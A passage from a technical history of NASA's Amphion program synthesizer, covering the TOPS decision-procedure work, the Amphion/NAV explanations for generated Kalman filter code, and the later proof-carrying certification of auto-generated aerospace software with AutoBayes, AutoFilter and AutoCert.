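The upper axiom is easy to read: if b is a body, the point it stands for is its center. But SNARK would have to prove that b is a body each time it used the axiom. The team chose the lower version, where the label `body` replaces the test, so SNARK can apply the equation by matching alone. This is faster, but a reader has to know what the label means. Roach and Van Baalen warn that such changes make axioms harder to verify and maintain. The case for verifying the theory only once had depended on simple, declarative axioms, but a working system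 needed the tuned ones.

### Why conversions cause an explosion

Conversions between time systems show how a few true and simple axioms can overwhelm a prover. SPICE supports several formats for time. In the UTC calendar format, a time is a piece of text with a date and clock reading, while ephemeris time is a single number. Let `time(s, c)` stand for the moment that the value c represents in time system s. The domain theory contained three axioms of this form:

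```
time(s1, c) = time(s2, convert(s1, s2, c))

convert(s, s, c) = c
convert(s2, s3, convert(s1, s2, c)) = convert(s1, s3, c)
```

The last two equations remove unnecessary conversions, so SNARK could use them as one-way rewrite rules. The first equation is the time version of the axiom that converts coordinates between frames. Like that axiom, it had to be used in both directions, so SNARK applied it by paramodulation.

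As with `to_cart` in the toy proof, the axiom applies to its own results. Without the rewrite rules, a single moment would have endlessly many descriptions:

```
time(UTC, c)
time(Ephemeris, convert(UTC, Ephemeris, c))
time(UTC, convert(Ephemeris, UTC, convert(UTC, Ephemeris, c)))
...
```

All of them are correct, and their form gives the prover no good way to pick the one that a later routine will accept. The rewrite rules reduce the third line to the first, but only after SNARK has used a step to produce it. They also don't determine which system to convert to, and these choices multiply. If a problem involves three points in time and the library has four time systems, there are 4³ = 64 ways to assign a system to each point, and the prover may face similar choices for coordinate frames. The `lightlike` axioms create a similar problem, because the prover can work out each photon's journey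 forward or backward.

### Replacing axioms with procedures

Jeffrey Van Baalen of the University of Wyoming had already worked on a similar problem in logic puzzles from graduate admission tests. Students solve these in minutes, often by drawing a diagram, but a general theorem prover could take hours. Van Baalen's program DRAT (Designing Representations for Analytical Tasks) looked for groups of axioms that described a standard mathematical structure and replaced each group with a decision procedure, an algorithm that answers every question of one narrow kind.

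Suppose R(a, b) means that a and b are the same age. If R(a, b) and R(b, c) are true, so is R(a, c). A general prover has to derive this from axioms about R, which also allow many useless inferences. A decision procedure can store the people as points in a graph, link those of the same age, and check whether a path connects a to c. On twenty puzzles, DRAT made the prover about a hundred times faster on average.

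In 1995 Lowry and Van Baalen wrote a conversion procedure by hand and used different versions of it to replace Amphion's axioms for time systems, coordinate frames and similar representations. They then tried different versions of the prover on 40 specifications. The version with neither the usual search strategy nor the procedures found no proof within 100 minutes, and they abandoned it. The prover solved all 40 problems with the strategy alone. When the procedures were added, it solved them all in about a tenth of the time on average.

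In one case, the procedures reduced the search from 430 steps and 289 seconds to 58 steps and 15 seconds. The average step also took less than half as long. The gains may partly reflect the choice of axioms, because Lowry and Van Baalen had targeted parts of the theory that had already needed manual tuning.

They wanted to automate this work so that NAIF's staff could extend Amphion without help from experts in theorem proving. Their planned system, Meta-Amphion, would produce an efficient program synthesizer from a domain theory. The design also included an interface for entering axioms, a search for missing axioms, and a way to verify the axioms against the subroutines' code. That verification could have addressed one of Amphion's main weaknesses, since the proofs relied on descriptions of the subroutines that nobody had formally checked. Much of the design remained unfinished. Lowry and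 colleagues called Meta-Amphion long-range research in 1998, and Buntine and colleagues were still building the interface in 1999.

### TOPS, the working prototype

The part of Meta-Amphion that replaced axioms did become a working prototype. Steve Roach developed it as a doctoral project at Wyoming and called it TOPS, for Theory Operationalization for Program Synthesis. It started from a domain theory and a library of templates for decision procedures.

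TOPS considered each relation in the abstract theory separately. For `lightlike`, it tested the relation's mathematical properties and selected a template that fitted them. It then had SNARK solve the general problem in advance, once for an unknown arrival time and once for an unknown departure time, and stored the solutions, the functions `received` and `sent`, in a table. Finally, TOPS took each original axiom about `lightlike` out of the theory and tested whether SNARK could prove it using the new procedure. If SNARK could prove every axiom, TOPS removed them all permanently; otherwise, it discarded the procedure and left the theory unchanged.

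SNARK also needed new inference rules to work with the procedures. These rules divided each statement into conditions for the procedures and a remainder for SNARK. Suppose a statement requires light to leave the Sun at an unknown time t1 and reach Mars at an unknown time t2. SNARK set this condition aside while it worked on the rest. Once another inference had fixed t2, the procedure looked up the solution:

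```
t1 := sent(Sun, Mars, t2)
```

This removed the kind of dead end that the `received` axiom could cause in the Jupiter problem. A procedure could also detect conditions that contradicted each other, and SNARK then dropped that line of search. Van Baalen and Roach proved that the new rules were sound, meaning they could not lead from true statements to a false one.

Roach and Van Baalen compared TOPS with an untuned version of Amphion/NAIF and one that experts had tuned by hand. Their 27 specifications ranged from trivial ones to ones with dozens of conditions, and 13 came from problems that domain experts had posed. The hand-tuned theory had 330 axioms and the others about 320. TOPS built five procedures from two templates, one for conversions and one for relations like `lightlike`.

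The number of inference steps the untuned system needed grew exponentially with the size of the specification. Unlike the untuned system in the 1995 test, this one still used general-purpose search tactics. The number of steps grew much more slowly for both tuned systems, and the growth rate for TOPS was about a third of that for the hand-tuned system. Van Baalen and Roach add that the systems sometimes generated different programs for the same specification, but these always computed the same values.

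The experts had adjusted the search and rewritten axioms, while TOPS added decision procedures. Roach and Van Baalen attribute TOPS's advantage to that difference. The 1995 test had already shown that handwritten procedures could greatly speed up a tuned system. TOPS automated their construction and could rebuild them from scratch after a change to the domain theory, so people could keep the axioms in a simple form that was easier to check. People still had to check the axioms, because TOPS derived its tables from them and would have copied any false conversion into the tables.

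The experiment covered only solar system geometry, and the library held the two templates that this subject needed. Roach and Van Baalen expected dramatic gains only where a procedure could look up its answers in a table, as it can for conversions and light times. They hoped to extend TOPS to subjects that need more complicated reasoning. In *Automated Procedure Construction for Deductive Synthesis* (2005), they still wrote that deductive synthesis systems had not come into widespread use because usable ones were hard to build.

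## From Amphion/NAV to certificates for generated code, 1998 to the present

Certification, like tuning, was an obstacle to wider use. Amphion's programs helped scientists plan and interpret observations, where a wrong answer mostly wastes time, but an error in software that steers a spacecraft can lose the mission, so that code needs certification before launch. In *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions* (2002), Lowry argued that certifying such software costs more than developing it. A code generator therefore saves little money unless it also makes certification cheaper.

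The commercial code generators that aerospace engineers used at the time were black boxes. Engineers could verify the model they gave the generator, but with few exceptions this did not count toward certifying the generated code. Standards for airborne software such as DO-178B also require traceability, so that reviewers can connect the evidence to the code it concerns. Denney and Fischer (2005) wrote in *Formal Safety Certification of Auto-Generated Aerospace Software* that trust in generated code had traditionally depended on qualifying the generator, which means verifying the tool itself. But Gamboa, Cowles and Van Baalen (2003) pointed out in *On the Verification of Synthesized Kalman Filters* that a generator can be much more complex than the programs it writes.

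Amphion was less opaque than a commercial generator, because SNARK's proof contained the reason for every call. But few reviewers could read such a proof, and even Amphion's developers had trouble working back from a program to the axioms. In *Explaining Synthesized Software*, VanBaalen, Robinson and colleagues (1998) wrote that when a program misbehaved, it was hard to tell whether the specification or an axiom was at fault. Someone who noticed the wrong angle from the Jupiter program would have had to search the axioms, and perhaps the translator as well, to find where one misplaced subtraction came from. VanBaalen and colleagues were building a tool to trace these connections and insert explanations into the code as comments.

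### Amphion/NAV and the Kalman filter

The Ames group developed this idea further in a new application, which *Amphion/NAV* (Whittle, Van Baalen and colleagues, 2001) presented as a successor to the solar system version. Amphion/NAV generated programs for state estimation, which means working out a vehicle's position, velocity and orientation from imperfect sensors. Mistakes in such software are expensive. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, launched in 1998, after one program supplied thrust data in English units and another read the data as metric.

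The standard method of state estimation is the Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts the vehicle's state and corrects the prediction with new measurements. Suppose the filter predicts that an aircraft is at an altitude of 100 meters, with a variance (expected squared error) of 4. An altimeter with a variance of 12 reads 106 meters. The filter gives the prediction three times as much weight as the reading, because its variance is a third as large. The new estimate is 101.5 meters, with a variance of 3, so it is more reliable than the prediction or the reading. The filter then predicts the next altitude from this estimate.

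A real filter tracks many quantities together, so the estimate is a vector and the variance becomes a matrix. If the vehicle's behavior and the sensor readings follow linear equations with Gaussian errors, the filter's estimates have the smallest possible mean squared error.

A user of Amphion/NAV supplied four kinds of information:

- a process model, describing how the state changes over time, such as how an inertial navigation system drifts
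- the characteristics of the sensors
- the geometry relating the vehicle to places such as radio beacons
- the architecture, for example one filter that combines all the sensors or several separate ones

SNARK then worked much as it had for Jupiter. A series of transformations turned its witnesses into C++ code that called the library of Octave, a free counterpart to the mathematical software Matlab. If simulating the program showed that its altitude estimates were too rough, the user could add a radio altimeter to the specification and generate the program again.

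### Tracing code back to the axioms

Amphion/NAV also generated a document that explained each part of the program. It built the explanations from the derivation tree, which has the finished program at its root and the axioms and specification at its leaves. Each inference matched some terms with others, and the system recorded these matches as "explanation equalities", which link a position in the program to positions in earlier formulas.

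The equalities show where a term came from, but engineers also needed an explanation in words. So the developers attached text templates to the axioms, with blanks for the axioms' variables. One axiom could have several templates, each for a different position in the axiom.

The toy program from the beginning of this history, `euclidist(a, to_cart(b))`, can show how the pieces fit together. Suppose the Same point axiom has the template "the Cartesian coordinates of *q*" at the term `to_cart(q)`, and the Distance axiom has "needed because `euclidist` accepts only Cartesian points" at its second argument. To explain `to_cart(b)`, the algorithm takes four steps:

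1. It follows the equalities back through the proof. The term filled the second argument in the Distance axiom and came from `to_cart(q)` in the Same point axiom, where *q* matched the input *b*.
2. It collects the templates attached to those two positions.
3. It fills the blank *q* with *b*, the corresponding term in the specification.
4. It joins the texts in the order given by the derivation tree: "the Cartesian coordinates of *b*, needed because `euclidist` accepts only Cartesian points".

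The document was available in print and as web pages with links from the program. Reviewers could use it to check whether a statement had a sensible reason. It was not independent evidence that the statement was correct, because a false axiom with a plausible template would produce a plausible explanation of wrong code.

In *Automating Traceability for Generated Software Artifacts*, Richardson and Green later called this approach "technically sound but heavyweight". It worked well for purely deductive synthesis, but the developers had to modify the entire synthesis system, which would be impractical for a generator from another company.

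Their alternative treated the generator as a black box. They changed one line of a specification at a time, generated the program again, and noted which lines of code differed. In one experiment they made 67 changes to a specification for the attitude control of the Deep Space 1 probe. Eighteen stopped the generator from producing a program, 19 had no effect, and the other 30 linked 143 of the program's 235 lines of actual code to the specification. The method took little effort to set up, but the links didn't show why a change in one place affected another.

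### From proofs to schemas

Purely deductive synthesis was hard to scale up, so by then the group's newer systems, AutoBayes and AutoFilter, assembled programs from schemas. A schema is a ready-made algorithm with empty slots and conditions for when it applies. AutoBayes generates programs for statistical data analysis, and AutoFilter generates Kalman filters. *Automating the Implementation of Kalman Filter Algorithms* (Whittle and Schumann, 2004) describes how AutoFilter chooses among several variants of the filter.

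*Certification Support for Automatically Generated Programs* (Schumann, Fischer and colleagues, 2003) gives an example of a schema for finding the maximum of a function. It applies only if the function has a derivative. The schema sets the derivative to zero and tries to solve the equation algebraically. If this works, the generated code is a single assignment. Otherwise the schema produces a loop that starts from a guess and moves toward the maximum step by step. Other schemas fill in the starting value and each step's length and direction.

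Schemas supply loops without requiring the prover to discover an induction, but the generator proves less about the resulting program. It checks each schema's conditions to ensure that the schema fits the problem, but does not prove that the code inside is correct. A programming error in a schema can therefore end up in every program that uses it. In *Synthesizing Certified Code* (2002), Whalen, Schumann and Fischer considered this level of trust unacceptable for navigation software. They also argued that even a complete synthesis proof would be a poor certificate, because regulators ask about specific safety properties and the relevant parts are difficult to extract from a very large proof.

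They solved this by checking each generated program separately. The approach was adapted from proof-carrying code, in which the producer of downloaded software supplies a proof that it is safe and the user's computer checks the proof. They started from a safety policy, a property that every program must have whatever it computes, such as never reading or writing outside an array. The generator annotates the code with facts that should hold at particular points. A separate tool, the verification condition generator, works backward through the program and produces logical formulas called verification conditions. If an automatic theorem prover can prove all of them, the program satisfies the policy, and the proofs serve as its certificate.

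Writing the annotations had been the main practical obstacle to this kind of verification. Every loop needs an invariant, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats, and programmers normally have to write these by hand. The developers of AutoBayes put annotation templates into the schemas, so the generator could fill in the code and its annotations together.

### A worked example: staying inside an array

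Whalen and colleagues tested the method on a program that sorts photons by their energy. N photons come from M sources, and the program has to estimate which photon came from which source. The array `c` holds an initial guess for each photon, as a source number from 0 to M − 1. The table `q` has a row for each photon and a column for each source. This loop puts a 1 in the column of the guessed source:

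```
FOR k := 0 TO N - 1 DO
    q[k, c[k]] := 1.0;
END
```

The safety policy requires both positions in `q` to be inside the table, so k must be at least 0 and less than N, and `c[k]` must be at least 0 and less than M. The loop's limits settle the first requirement but say nothing about the contents of `c`. The schema supplies that fact as an annotation: every entry of `c` is a valid source number. In simplified form, the verification condition is:

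```
    (for all a:  0 <= a < N  =>  0 <= c[a] < M)
  & 0 <= k <= N - 1
=>
    0 <= k < N  &  0 <= c[k] < M
```

The prover can prove it just by substituting k for a. The annotation also needs a proof at the point where the program fills `c`. An earlier loop sets every entry of `q` to zero without changing `c`, so the generator can carry the annotation past that loop to where the proof needs it.

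A wrong annotation does not produce a false certificate. In the code that Whalen and colleagues print, the annotation says `c[a] <= M` instead of `c[a] < M`. This allows `c[k]` to equal M, one column past the end of the table, so the prover could not prove the condition. If an annotation claimed too much, the proof would fail at the point where the program was supposed to make the annotation true.

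Whalen and colleagues also ran PolySpace, a commercial tool that analyzes code for errors without annotations, on a C version of the program. PolySpace took about an hour and could not show that `q[k, c[k]]` was safe, but it found a possible overflow in a loop counter, which the safety policy didn't cover.

### How many conditions the provers could prove

AutoBayes turned the photon program's 19-line specification into about 380 lines of code in under a second, and the annotations brought the total to 2,116 lines. The policy covered array bounds and division by zero, and produced 69 proof tasks. The prover E-Setheo solved 65 right away and the other four after the team split each in two. In a similar experiment, Schumann and colleagues checked that a program never used a variable before giving it a value. That program had 290 lines of code, or more than 1,700 with annotations, and E-Setheo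 proved 68 of 70 tasks without manual help.

Denney, Fischer and Schumann (2004), in *Using Automated Theorem Provers to Certify Auto-Generated Aerospace Software*, tested a rebuilt system on four programs. AutoFilter generated two of them, the Deep Space 1 program and part of a simulation of the Space Shuttle docking with the International Space Station. AutoBayes generated the other two, which analyzed images from the Hubble Space Telescope. The table gives the number of verification conditions for each safety policy after simplification. A dash means the team did not apply the policy.

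| Program | Lines of code | Array bounds | Variables set before use | Sensor inputs used | Matrices symmetric | Vectors sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1 | 431 | 1 | 74 | 21 | 865 | – |
| Docking simulation | 755 | 4 | 71 | 1 | 480 | – |
| Image segmentation | 517 | 1 | 121 | – | – | 14 |
| Curve fitting | 1,039 | 20 | 316 | – | – | – |

Two of these 1,989 conditions were false, one for each AutoFilter program, because the specifications did not use every element of the initial state. The team left these two out of the prover tests, and one version of E-Setheo proved all the others with a limit of 60 seconds each. In *Adding Assurance to Automatically Generated Code*, Denney, Fischer and Schumann report that E-Setheo proved every condition for both AutoFilter programs, which is hard to reconcile with the two false ones.

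The provers did much worse without simplification. In a larger evaluation, *An Empirical Evaluation of Automated Theorem Provers in Software Certification* (Denney, Fischer and Schumann, 2005), the prover Vampire solved 8.5 percent of the original conditions and 99.8 percent of the simplified ones for the policy that variables must have a value before use. Even the higher rate can be misleading, because a single unproved condition leaves a program without a certificate.

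Some of the difficult conditions looked trivial, such as that a symmetric matrix stays symmetric if only its diagonal changes. E-Setheo could not prove this for a 2-by-2 matrix with two changes. Another prover, Spass, proved that case but failed with a third change, and the real programs had matrices of up to 6 by 6 with 36 changes. The team added rewrite rules to handle such cases before the conditions reached a prover. For the vector policy, some rules carried out the central steps of the proof. The team left nearly all the provers at their standard settings and put the expert knowledge into the simplifier, whereas Amphion's developers had tuned SNARK and its axioms.

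### What the certificates guarantee

A certificate covers only the properties in its safety policy, whereas Amphion's proof covered the user's whole specification. Unlike that proof, however, a certificate remains valid even if the generator contains errors. A Kalman filter program can stay within its array bounds, set every variable before use and still give the wrong altitude, so Denney and colleagues wrote that their method did not replace testing.

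Anyone relying on a certificate still has to trust the safety policy and the verification condition generator, which the team kept simple enough to check by reading. The rewrite rules and the axioms given to the prover must also be correct, because a bad rule could turn a false condition into a true one. A proof checker can remove the need to trust the theorem prover, since checking a proof is much simpler than finding one.

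In 2005, E-Setheo's proofs had no independent checker. The team did have Ivy, a formally verified checker that worked with an older prover, Otter. Together, Otter and Ivy handled all the simplified array conditions, but only 89 percent of those about setting variables before use and 65 percent of those about sensor inputs. Fewer programs therefore had fully checked certificates than E-Setheo's results suggest.

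A certificate's usefulness also depends on the choice of policy. Array-bounds and initialization checks would not have caught the misplaced subtraction in the Jupiter program, which combined two vectors from different coordinate frames. Amphion's developers were working on a more suitable check. *Certifying Domain-Specific Policies* (Lowry, Pressburger and Rosu, 2001) proposed checking code for properties of its subject matter, including the consistent use of coordinate frames. This check tracks each vector's frame through the program. It would probably have rejected the subtraction, but it would not have detected that the program read the camera's boresight from the wrong entries of a matrix.

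### What carried over from Amphion

Amphion/NAV descends directly from Amphion/NAIF. Both extracted programs from SNARK's proofs, and several of the same people built them. AutoFilter is less closely related. Whittle and Schumann worked on both Amphion/NAV and AutoFilter, which generate the same kind of program, and Richardson and Green list Amphion as an earlier system from the same group. AutoFilter also shares Amphion's aim of producing trustworthy code from specifications, but it builds code from schemas instead of extracting it from a proof, and its certificates follow the design of proof-carrying code.

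Certification later became independent of the group's own generators. Putting annotations into schemas required access to the generator's source code, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial product. Ewen Denney and Bernd Fischer therefore developed AutoCert, which infers annotations by looking for known patterns in finished code. They began applying it to code from Real-Time Workshop, a commercial generator for Matlab models. *Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software* explains that NASA needed such a tool because engineers increasingly generated actual flight code but still had to test and certify all of it, since the generators were usually not qualified.

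AutoCert was also used to explain code to reviewers. Denney and Fischer (2009), in *A Verification-Driven Approach to Traceability and Documentation for Auto-Generated Mathematical Software*, note that reviewers have to match textbook formulas to code and check units and coordinate frames that the model may not state. Amphion/NAV had derived its explanations from the proof that created the program, whereas AutoCert derived them from a later verification. Basir, Denney and Fischer (2011), in *Building Heterogeneous Safety Cases for Automatically Generated Code*, then built a safety case around the formal analysis, combining the proofs with evidence from other sources. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use.

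Other researchers have returned to extracting programs from proofs. In 2023 Petra Hozzová, Laura Kovács, Chase Norman and Andrei Voronkov extended the theorem prover Vampire to synthesize programs without loops or recursion. Their method uses Green's answer literals and allows only computable operations in the final program. In 2024 Hozzová and colleagues added recursion. The prover now applies the induction axioms that Green had to write by hand.
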